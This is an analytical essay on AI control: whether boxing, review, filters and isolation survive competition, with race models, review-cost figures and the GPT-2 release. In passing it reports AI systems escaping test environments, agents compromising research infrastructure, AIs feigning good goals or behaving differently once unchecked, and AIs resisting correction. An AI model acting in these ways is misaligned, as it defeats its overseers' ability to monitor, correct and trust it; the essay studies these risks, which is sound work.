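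Bostrom found faults in capability control that don't depend on careless owners. An AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and even small interactions are hard to eliminate. Stunting an AI means limiting its abilities or information. It is hard to do this enough to make the AI safe and still leave it useful, and a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information. Tripwires, another of his methods, shut the system down if it crosses some boundary. They are meant to catch a bad AI rather than get work out of it.

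He gave his ranking most plainly a little later, at the opening of chapter 12, where he described capability control as temporary and auxiliary at best. He said that people would have to master motivation selection unless they planned to keep a superintelligence bottled up forever. The loosening argument, that owners won't keep a useful machine confined, could be one reason to reject that plan. But Bostrom could also have rejected it because the machine might escape, or because confining it would waste the enormous good it could do, so his ranking would survive if the loosening argument turned out to be false.

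In Chapter 10, which compares oracles with AIs that act, Bostrom did treat the operator as a danger, though of another kind. An oracle could give its owner great power and offers little protection against foolish use of its answers, so the owner could do a lot of damage without letting the AI out of its box.

### What oracle researchers took for granted

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom judged the design mainly on whether people could contain the AI and get accurate answers from it. They found most control methods discouraging. They thought every design should include physical confinement, but that it wasn't enough, and that the other methods were insufficient, problematic or dangerous. They still thought an oracle was probably safer than an unrestricted AI, because containment and accuracy are strictly simpler problems than making a general AI safe, and more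 tools are available when the AI is boxed. A reader could easily conclude that solving the technical problems would make the world safe.

In a 2018 online discussion, Sotala complained that, as far as he could find, four papers on confinement published between 2010 and 2016 discussed only whether containment was feasible. He could recall only his own papers discussing in any detail the problem that remains when containment succeeds. He thought Yudkowsky had briefly mentioned something similar, but had mostly answered proposals for oracles by saying that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

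Sotala thought this was bad tactics too. When a newcomer suggests boxing, the usual reply is that you can't box something smarter than you, sometimes with a reference to Yudkowsky's experiments, in which a person playing a boxed AI tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. The conversation then gets sidetracked into debating whether intelligence is magic and how far to trust the experiments. An argument about owners and competitors would avoid both disputes.

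Sotala accepted that the person he was arguing with was better placed to know what the researchers thought, and that person said they had never missed the point. According to this person, everyone who had done useful work on oracles recognised that letting several organisations keep one for a significant time would end the world. The researchers were working on the narrower question of whether you could use an oracle to save the world if you had the only one for six months. They didn't write this down because it sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

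This is one person's account of other people's private views, and it's hard to disprove because it covers only researchers who had made a "useful" contribution. If it's right, though, the loosening argument had more influence than the published papers suggest. These researchers accepted that a box wouldn't stay shut for long in a world with several of them. They concluded that the first owner should use the time to get ahead of everyone else, rather than that safety should come from an AI's goals instead of restraints. That plan needs a project with a clear lead and an owner whom others would be right to trust with that much power.

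### Would competition spare good goals?

Competition threatens an AI's good goals as well as its confinement, as Vinge's point about built-in rules implied. Supporters of safety through goals therefore have to explain why good goals would survive that pressure when confinement would not.

Yudkowsky expected that giving the AI good goals would take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed for the rest of the project, so a rival that skipped this work would gain less than it might from better funding or cleverer staff. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that researchers could breed AIs by directed evolution instead of designing them. The work on goals would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects but not with a hundred. If each project has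 a 95% chance of doing the work properly, the probability that all of them do is about 60% for ten projects and 0.6% for a hundred. Modern developers, who train very large networks on vast amounts of computing power, are arguably closer to this exception than to the careful design he had in mind.

He applied similar reasoning to one precaution, deliberately managing an AI's ascent to greater intelligence. He advised a project to do this quickly enough that a less careful project gains no significant advantage, so the time spent has to be small compared with the usual gaps between projects. A project can delay for a month if its nearest rival is a year behind, but not if the rival is three weeks behind. This is about as close as the book comes to the loosening argument.

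The other kind of cost arises when a working AI refuses to do something profitable. Yudkowsky looked forward to such refusals. He imagined a Friendly AI at DoubleClick, an online advertising company, refusing to target adverts for cigarette firms and telling the customer to "go buy a tool-level AI" instead. He expected a Friendly AI to work enthusiastically on defences against nanotechnology and flatly refuse to develop weapons with it. But he recognised that a company might not want a "hyper-wary morality" in its data-mining system if the system was going to argue with the chief executive about layoffs. For commercial projects he recommended a lighter regime, in which developers build each structural feature one step before it becomes necessary and supply the 10% of moral content that does 90% of the work.

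Suppose the advertising company runs 1,000 campaigns a year at a profit of $10,000 each, and 50 of them are for cigarettes. A Friendly AI refuses those 50, which costs the company $500,000. But if it's also the better AI and earns 10% more on the other 950, it brings in an extra $950,000, so the company prefers it to the tool. The company would most like to use both, with the Friendly AI on 950 campaigns and the tool on the 50 it refuses. Competition hasn't removed the AI's good values in this case, but the cigarette adverts still run. That may be tolerable for cigarettes, but it wouldn't be for a job that could kill everybody.

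### Three replies

One possible reply is that the values that matter most for safety cost an operator almost nothing. An AI that won't deceive its own customer is worth more to that customer, though it is worth less if it also won't help the customer deceive other people. A wish not to exterminate or overpower humanity would hardly ever lose an operator a sale, so competition gives operators no reason to remove it.

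This seems right as far as it goes, but competition gives developers no reason to instill that wish either, or to check that it's real. An AI that only behaves as if it had good goals sells just as well until the difference matters. The reply therefore holds only if developers can get the crucial values cheaply, or will pay for them without any reward from the market. It also doesn't cover an AI that is cautious about risky actions in general, since that kind of caution costs money every day.

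Another reply is that the first successful project would end the race. Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single AI that improves itself to superintelligence and gains, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power. He called it a Transition Guide because its purpose would be to see humanity safely through the development of later technologies. Once it had that power, competition could no longer wear down any safeguards.

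Relying on a decisive winner requires strong assumptions. The takeoff has to be fast, the leading project has to be the one that took care over goals, and the rest of the world has to be unable to interfere. The same assumptions would also make temporary confinement workable. If one project is far enough ahead to finish its work on goals without being overtaken, it's far enough ahead to keep its AI confined in the meantime. The researchers who wanted a single oracle for six months held roughly this position. A supporter of the doctrine who relies on a decisive winner can't also argue that rivals make confinement hopeless.

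The last reply is that goals, unlike boxes, give an AI reason to resist their removal. Yudkowsky wrote that a finished Friendly AI would be independent of its programmers and would refuse any request from them that it would refuse from anyone else. An owner who wanted to remove its scruples about cigarettes would have to overcome the AI's resistance.

But that protection exists only once the AI is mature. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to follow its programmers' decisions even when they looked badly mistaken, after complaining as much as possible, because at that stage humans are more likely to be right. He made an exception for programmers who are malicious or adversarial. A programmer under commercial pressure may be neither. She might see the AI repeatedly refusing paying customers, decide it has misunderstood what Friendliness requires, and correct it. A design that welcomes correction gives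 the AI no strong reason to object. If designers let it resist, it could also refuse to give up a mistaken goal, like the AI that won't stop painting cars green.

### Who makes the operators choose good goals?

Yudkowsky trusted the researchers to choose good goals. He wrote that Friendliness was already favoured because the most advanced projects would have the brightest people, who were the most likely to cope with the problem. He expected a committee or Congress to make things worse by demanding features that sounded "unbreakable" or "nontamperable", which would put the adversarial attitude into law. If society outlawed AI research, he thought, the leading project would more likely belong to a rogue state or a fringe group that cared less about Friendliness. The Singularity Institute later justified its focus on benevolent motives partly by arguing that AI's competitive advantages would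 make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. In this literature, then, competition was more important to the case against treaties and bans than to the case against boxes.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the Institute had made a fundamental error by failing to recognise how important the political process is in creating safe AI. The loosening argument strengthens his objection, since owners who won't accept the burden of keeping an AI confined are unlikely to accept the burden of giving it good goals. Karnofsky later made a similar argument about programmers who race for power. A law could require both confinement and good goals, but if laws can't hold against competition, safety through goals is in doubt as well as confinement.

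Sotala and Yampolskiy took a more moderate position that included both approaches, and sorted the most promising proposals by time. For the medium term they listed regulation, merging people with machines, confinement, oracles, and deliberate weaknesses in an AI's motivation. For the long term they listed value learning, in which the AI works out what people value, and AIs with human-like architectures. This fits their view, described earlier, that oracles are a stepping stone.

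On this ordering, confinement gives researchers time to learn how to build good goals, so it can be useful even if the loosening argument is true, provided operators keep restraints in place for long enough. If the work on goals takes eight years, restraints that last ten years are enough, but restraints that competition loosens after two cover only a quarter of the time needed.

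## Does restraining an AI make it less useful?

How long operators keep a restraint depends partly on what they lose by keeping it, and the first premise of the loosening argument is that they lose something with every restraint. For years people could discuss this only in the abstract, mostly by arguing about tool AI. By 2026 companies were using enough AI for researchers to measure some of the losses.

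### Would a tool be good enough?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), the full version of the critique described earlier, Karnofsky argued that a tool would lose very little. He suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence consists of considering possible actions and scoring each one, so an AI could do all of that thinking without being instructed to act. One of his examples was Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!* program, which answered aloud but could just as easily have displayed its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

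Karnofsky was comparing tools with agents, an alternative he considered close to hopeless. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that an AI's goals were Friendly. Someone who believes that should accept a tool even if it is far less useful than an agent. Karnofsky therefore had little reason to work out how much less useful a tool would be, but a company choosing between two products needs to know.

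Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the person reviewing the tool's proposals would often be unable to judge them. Suppose the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as predicted. If people approve the proposal on faith, their approval adds no safety, and if they reject it, they lose the cure. They could instead make the protein and test it, as medicine already does with new drugs, but this restraint may delay the cure by years.

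Karnofsky had also claimed that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky was noticing only the small part of software that interacts with people. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. More often than not, Yudkowsky wrote, human advice is "either too costly or doesn't provide enough benefit".

His examples are all tiny, frequent decisions that are easy to reverse. The driver who never hears about the fuel mixture still chooses the destination, and approving one route per trip takes a few seconds. Both men could therefore be right about the cases they had in mind. Whether an approval step is worth the delay depends on how many decisions it covers, how long each takes to judge, and how much harm a bad one would do.

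Gwern argued that a human step can reduce accuracy as well as speed, citing advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human partners mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested, which still helped a great deal. From about 2007, by this account, the same human step became a handicap, and wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

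Chess players could see when human help stopped improving a computer's play, because every game ends in a clear result and losing one does little harm. In most work it's harder to tell. Gwern says that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and doubts whether pilots still make flying safer. But accident counts leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

### Does an AI have to act in order to learn?

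Gwern's less familiar argument is that acting will also make an AI more intelligent, so an AI restricted to giving advice would fall behind even at that. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It rose from professional to superhuman strength only after playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. The problem is worse for robots. A large record of random arm movements would include hardly any successful grips, so a program that learned only from the record would never learn to hold a cup, but one that can try its best guess, see it fail and try again will make progress.

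Gwern admits that systems which learn by acting are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, and calls reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

The argument applies much more to training than to use. Developers could let a Go program play itself millions of times and then sell it as an adviser that only suggests moves, and it would keep everything it had learned. Many of Gwern's examples of useful actions are also internal to the AI, such as choosing which part of an image to study closely or which training example to look at next. Requiring approval for outside actions would not restrict these internal actions. Confinement during training does hinder an AI that needs new data from real-world experiments, as in robotics or chemistry.

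Language models complicate the argument further. They acquired many abilities passively, by predicting text that people had already written. Gwern still counts them as a point against tools, since GPT-3 could imitate agents convincingly after being trained on prediction alone. The If Anyone Builds It website adds that AIs tend to become more agent-like as developers train them to be more effective, and cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If that's right, a developer can't count on a capable system being a docile tool by nature. The developer can still withhold permissions, but that is a different kind of restraint and has to be judged by its own drawbacks.

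Even a perfect tool might recommend its own release. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post that grew out of a discussion with the researcher Daniel Dewey, describes asking a tool for the best plan that stays within its controller's resources. The AI is one of those resources, and possibly the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it carry out the work. The tool could recommend this without having any ambitions.

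### Drexler's bounded services

Vinge had attacked Drexler's earlier proposal to confine superhuman machines. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler questioned the comparison people had been making between one general agent and the same agent under restraint. He expected general ability to come instead from a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task such as translation, driving or engineering design. Developing new services would be one more service. Some services could be agents, as self-driving cars are, but he thought a single agent that did everything would offer no compelling value beyond what the collection provided.

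His reason was partly about engineering. A system might need to hold a witty conversation and drive a car well, but he found it implausible that training a single undifferentiated system on everything at once would produce the best results at both. This part of his argument has held up only partly. OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents to write code, troubleshoot their infrastructure and monitor experiments. That range is broader than one narrow service would cover, but still much narrower than that of a free-acting general agent with its own long-term projects.

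Drexler also answered the claim that people slow an AI down. He distinguished taking part in a process from guiding and monitoring it, and argued that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fast central loop. If every new kind of situation needs human advice once, supervising a single agent could be an intolerable burden, but owners whose agents pool their experience can divide the work. For example, if an agent will meet 10,000 kinds of situation that each need five minutes of advice, one owner would have to supply more than 800 hours of it, while a thousand owners whose agents learn together would supply 50 minutes each.

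Pooling across companies works for advice, which the agents can reuse, but not for approval. A person who approves 1,000 payments has to look at each one, however many other companies use the same agent. Pooling can reduce the number of unfamiliar cases, but if a rule requires a person to check every case, each case takes as much work as before.

Drexler also claimed that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on AI use among its own researchers, offers some support. By August 2026 the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, yet high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says that people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. However, the company is reporting on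 itself, and the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, since a one-page plan may redirect a hundred people.

### What human review costs

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines human review at one software company as AI multiplied the work that needed reviewing. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and covered 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually look over before accepting. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. Ten months later the engineers had roughly met it, and about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

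The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI programs rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but doubled the number they approved without comment.

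These figures allow a rough estimate of how much output the company would have lost by keeping its old standard. With 3.1 times as many pull requests and comments on 21% of them, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. If the company had insisted on comments for 39% of pull requests, and reviewers could have written no more than they did, output could have risen to only about 1.7 times the old level instead of 3.1, a loss of nearly half its pull requests. The true loss would probably have been smaller, since the company could have hired or trained more reviewers, and a reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the code carefully.

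He and colleagues also found that AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Late in the study, the company began accepting some changes after AI review alone, which would have made the delay look smaller than it was. The AI labels weren't randomly assigned, so differences in difficulty that the study didn't measure may explain some of the gap.

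Reviewing code may now cost about as much as writing it. By April 2026 the developers were each spending an average of $856 a month on the main AI coding tool and producing about 44 pull requests, or roughly $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, a reviewer costs that much in under 12 minutes.

The company could see those drawbacks much more easily than any benefit from the reviews it gave up. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly as human review declined, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that such measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain, and that the AI label may be applied more often to safer changes. A manager looking at the same figures could reasonably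 conclude that the abandoned reviews had done little good.

In the six months before OpenAI's September 2026 report, more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI measured this by having an AI classifier read records of the work, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Most people would call these interventions help rather than restraint. Some of the tasks would presumably have failed without them, so an operator who removed the person would have lost output. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary, and the figure doesn't show how many.

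The ratio of agent work to human work limits how closely people can supervise agents. With 3.1 agent-days for every human day, researchers who did nothing but watch agents could give each eight hours of agent work about two and a half hours of attention. Requiring a person to approve every step would therefore take a great deal of researchers' time at OpenAI, even though people still contribute to most of the longer successful tasks.

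### When checking pays for itself

The burden of a check is hard to judge without knowing the harm from the mistakes it prevents. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment that compares the two, in which reviewers checked drafted briefs, some containing a wrong figure, before the briefs went to a client. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3% and the true rate was 30%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the instructions gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review.

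The over-trusting reviews saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but they let a wrong figure reach the client in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when reviewers knew the true rate. The experiment counted each wrong figure as 600 minutes of later work, so the expected loss was 0.225 × 600, or 135 minutes per draft. The experiment assigned these minute values, and it used planted errors, which can be easier to catch than natural ones. But a 21-minute check that prevents an expected 135 minutes of later work makes the drafter more useful to whoever bears that loss, so the first premise is false for that person.

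In the experiment, the break-even point was about 95 minutes of damage per error, and below that the hurried reviewers were right to hurry. Checking was also easy to do well in this setting, because reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that got through came from reviewers who never looked up such a line. So giving reviewers a reason to stop checking is a greater danger than having them check badly.

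*Counting the Bandages* suggests that an operator who can tolerate an error rate of *q* should see about 3/*q* checked cases without an error before dropping review. An AI with an error rate of exactly *q* would pass that many checks only about 5% of the time. For a tolerable rate of 3%, the operator would need 100 clean cases, and an AI with that error rate would pass all 100 with a probability of 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 4.8%.

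The rule lets an operator stop reviewing routine work after relatively few checks, but makes it nearly impossible to stop where one error would be a disaster. If the tolerable error rate is one in a million, the operator needs three million checks without an error. Even then, the operator learns little about an AI that behaves differently once the checking stops, which was the danger in Bostrom's sandbox story.

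### Filters and wrongful refusals

A filter is a program that reads what goes into an AI or comes out of it and blocks whatever it classifies as dangerous. It takes none of the reviewers' time, so requests don't have to wait for review. The operator pays for extra computing on every request, and the filter blocks some harmless requests by mistake.

Even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless requests. Suppose an AI receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 of those while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. The filter blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, which make up about 98% of everything it blocks. An ordinary customer may still never notice it, because 99.5% of harmless requests go through, but a toxicologist whose work is close to the forbidden subject might run into it every day. A filter can therefore make an AI only slightly less useful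 on average while giving a few customers a strong reason to look elsewhere.

Engineers can reduce this loss of usefulness without weakening the restraint. If a better classifier catches the same 95 dangerous requests but wrongly blocks only 0.05% of the others, it stops 500 innocent requests instead of 5,000. Human review has much less room to improve in this way, because people can read only so much faster before they stop checking carefully.

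### What isolation costs

OpenAI published an unusually direct measurement of the effects of isolation after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. It shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with significant restrictions. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, although part of the drop came from OpenAI's two-week pause on training some models.

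On 7 August OpenAI added restrictions to its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Researchers could now run Astra only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

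Isolation therefore set back work on Astra considerably, but it had little effect on the company's overall use of its hardware because the researchers had other uses for the machines. This doesn't show how much research the company lost, since an experiment on a weaker model may be worth much less than the Astra experiment it replaced. One week is also a short time to judge from. Some of the 59.2% may reflect the one-time work of moving into a new environment, and some may reflect slower work there, which would continue for as long as the restriction lasted. An operator who can't tell the two apart might abandon isolation just after most of the disruption has passed.

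Isolation makes an AI less useful mainly when its job depends on the outside world. An AI that proves theorems can work almost as well without a network connection, but one that books travel can't do its job. A coding agent falls in between, because it can work on a copy of the program but may need to download other people's code or query a live database.

### Restraints that let an AI do more

The first premise compares a restrained AI with the same AI running without restraints, but the operator may not have the second option. OpenAI's realistic alternative to a restricted training environment was no training environment, and some workloads resumed only because the stronger controls were in place. The restrictions therefore made the AI more useful than it would have been during a shutdown.

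A sandbox can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a coding agent must ask its user before running each of 40 commands that could change something, and the user takes three minutes to notice each request. The agent spends two hours waiting. If it works instead on an isolated copy of the program, its worst mistake can destroy only the copy, so the user can let it run and then review the finished result once, in 15 minutes. The agent is now both more confined and more autonomous, though a count of approvals alone would make this look like loosening.

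Trading approvals for a sandbox works only if the sandbox contains the AI and somebody reads the finished result. The July incident at OpenAI shows that isolation can fail. A user who switches off approvals without setting up the sandbox saves the same two hours, as long as nothing goes wrong.

Customers may also pay extra for a restraint that makes the product more reliable. Based on the figures from the experiment with the briefs, a client who suffers the consequences of wrong numbers should be willing to pay for up to 135 minutes of work to get a check that takes 21 minutes. But a brief with a wrong figure looks the same as a correct one when it arrives, so the client has to rely on an audit, a guarantee or the supplier's reputation. Without one of these, a supplier can skip the check, save the 21 minutes and charge the same price.

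### Which costs are falling?

The first premise holds best for human approval of every action, because the work of approving grows with the AI's output. Reviewing only a few consequential decisions takes much less work, because a company doesn't make three times as many strategic choices when it produces three times as much code. Filters and isolation fall between these. How much they reduce the AI's usefulness depends heavily on the job, and engineering can shrink the loss.

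Drexler's pooled learning should also reduce the supervision each task needs, since agents that have met more situations need to ask for help less often. But when an AI needs less help per task, its owners tend to give it more tasks, as OpenAI's researchers did through 2026. If output at the company that He and colleagues studied tripled again while the number of reviewers again grew 1.5-fold, and each reviewer commented as often as before, the share of changes that get a written human comment would fall from 21% to about 10%.

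## Does competition make developers drop safeguards?

A company that insists on human review may give up much of its output, but this loss pushes it to loosen restraints only if rivals gain by reviewing less and their gains hurt the company. These two conditions are premise 2 of the loosening argument. A 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explores the idea with a small mathematical model, in which competition lowers safety without always reducing it to zero.

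### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

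A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D* (the paper uses the Greek letter Δ). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is worth almost *s* − *D*. Overtaking is the better choice when

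*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore set safety as high as *D*/*e* but no higher, because any extra caution would tempt the runner-up to undercut it. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues explain that beyond this point the gain from winning doesn't make up for the added risk, and the algebra supports their explanation.

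With a lead of 0.3 and enmity *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If *e* falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The runner-up's expected payoff is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it accepts defeat and just under 0.3 if it overtakes, so it doesn't overtake. Doubling the lead to 0.6 while keeping *e* at 1 would also raise safety to 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues describe how competing teams might each cut their precautions a little in response to the others' cuts. The loosening argument predicts this step-by-step loosening, but in their model it stops before the leader gives up all its precautions, unless the leader has no lead at all.

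### Knowing where the others stand

In the model, each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and a number µ. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1), so leads shrink as more teams join. When µ is large, ability usually settles the race and cutting corners gains little, but when µ is close to zero, corner-cutting decides the winner and every team drops its precautions entirely.

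The risk also depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues worked out formulas for three cases, which give the following chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

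The risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own strength or their rivals'. A team in that position gains little by cutting precautions, because the cut seldom changes who wins but adds risk in every race the team would have won anyway. When each team knows only its own strength, weak teams cut precautions, though a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's strength is known to all, even a strong leader has to cut precautions if its closest rival is near.

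The paper's abstract goes further and says that the danger increases the more teams know. The bottom row is an exception, since full public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when capability counts for little and enmity is low. The body of the paper notes this.

AI companies publish benchmark scores whenever they release a model, which probably puts them nearest the right-hand column. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) raises a related concern. If developers share source code and scientific ideas, they will be closer together when advanced AI arrives, and a developer may then be unable to win while using any safety method that causes delay or limits performance. In the model's terms, openness shrinks *D*. Bostrom saw much less danger in sharing safety techniques.

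The model describes a single race with one winner and leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It also assumes that each increase in safety slows a developer by the same amount, whereas some real precautions cause almost no delay. These assumptions suit a race to superintelligence better than a market in which companies release a new AI model every few months and customers can leave a supplier they no longer trust.

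### One optimist is enough

The teams in the race model knowingly take risks to win. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that a harmful release can also come from well-meaning people who aren't competing. Suppose several people can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each will act if they estimate that it would serve the common good. The person who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the action's value.

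For example, if releasing a model would do one unit of harm, and each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit, a single developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release would do good. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 58% among five who judge independently and about 82% among ten. In practice, developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors won't be fully independent and the chance would rise more slowly with the number of developers.

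Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend giving weight to other people's judgment. A developer that finds that four equally informed rivals have all decided against release should doubt its own estimate. The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. When any one party has a veto, the most pessimistic member of the group will block things that would have done good.

This gives the loosening argument some support even without competitive pressure. But the problem is easier to fix than a race, because the developers all want the same thing and may only need to talk to each other.

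### Selection among the AIs themselves

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued more broadly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AIs will meet the three conditions for natural selection. In his account, AIs vary because developers build many different systems, their traits carry over because developers base new systems on old ones, and some variants spread more than others because companies and armed forces copy whichever ones serve them best. He expected this competition to favor AIs that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power.

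If freer AI systems keep replacing more restrained rivals over many generations, the process could eliminate good goals as easily as barriers. Hendrycks proposed combining careful design of AIs' motivations with constraints on what they can do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

Selection works faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose unscrupulous systems start with 1% of the market. They will take about 48 years to reach half if they multiply 10% faster each year than scrupulous ones, and about 11 years if they multiply 50% faster. A slow process gives buyers and governments plenty of time to change what they reward.

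Developers may well want to keep safeguards, because people choose which AI systems succeed, at least for now. Dog breeders have produced animals much gentler than wolves. Customers don't want an AI that deceives them, and if hospitals are allowed to buy only certified systems, caution becomes a commercial advantage. Hendrycks's conclusion holds only if buyers reward dangerous traits, either because they benefit at someone else's expense or because they can't tell dangerous systems from safe ones.

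### What rewards a careful developer

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote while working with OpenAI, describes the forces that discourage companies from dropping safeguards. In most industries, customers avoid products with a reputation for hurting people, courts make the manufacturer pay damages, and regulators can take the product off the market, so a drug company, for example, doesn't usually gain by skipping its trials.

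"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) doesn't claim that market forces, liability law and regulation will be strong enough to keep AI developers careful. A new technology can move faster than the law, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. The paper therefore predicts that developers will underinvest in safety unless they find ways to cooperate. It argues that a company's decision to cooperate depends on how far it trusts the others to do the same, what everyone gains if they do, what it loses by being careful alone, what it could gain by exploiting others' care, and how bad things get if everybody cuts corners.

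Liability can change whether competition makes developers drop safeguards. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 12 and the careful one earns 2. Each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both end up with 4. If cutting corners also carries an expected legal penalty of 3, a developer that does it earns 9 against a careful rival and 1 against a reckless one. Being careful would earn it 10 and 2, so it is now the better choice in both cases. Any penalty above 2 makes being careful the better choice. A penalty of 1 would still leave developers better off cutting corners, so it is reasonable to worry that small fines won't deter large companies.

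Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks competition can reward safety. He calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

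The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment story but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much such practices attract people. His larger objection is that Anthropic's rivals now have to run two races, one to the top on safety and one to superintelligence. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, the top on safety is still far too low.

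The best evidence for Amodei's view is in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a policy stating which safeguards a developer will apply at each level of dangerous capability. Eleven other companies then adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is close to the opposite of what premise 2 predicts. Publishing a framework costs little, though, and the harder test is whether developers keep the expensive safeguards.

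### GPT-2, an early trial

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but declined to publish the full version, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released a much smaller version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November.

OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so it lost no customers by withholding the full model. But other people could copy it. In August 2019, six months into the delay, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. After that, withholding GPT-2 did much less to limit access to such models.

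Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built another replication and would publish it, but changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. The discussion stopped his release, as work on the unilateralist's curse would lead us to hope, but it made little difference because someone else published a copy anyway.

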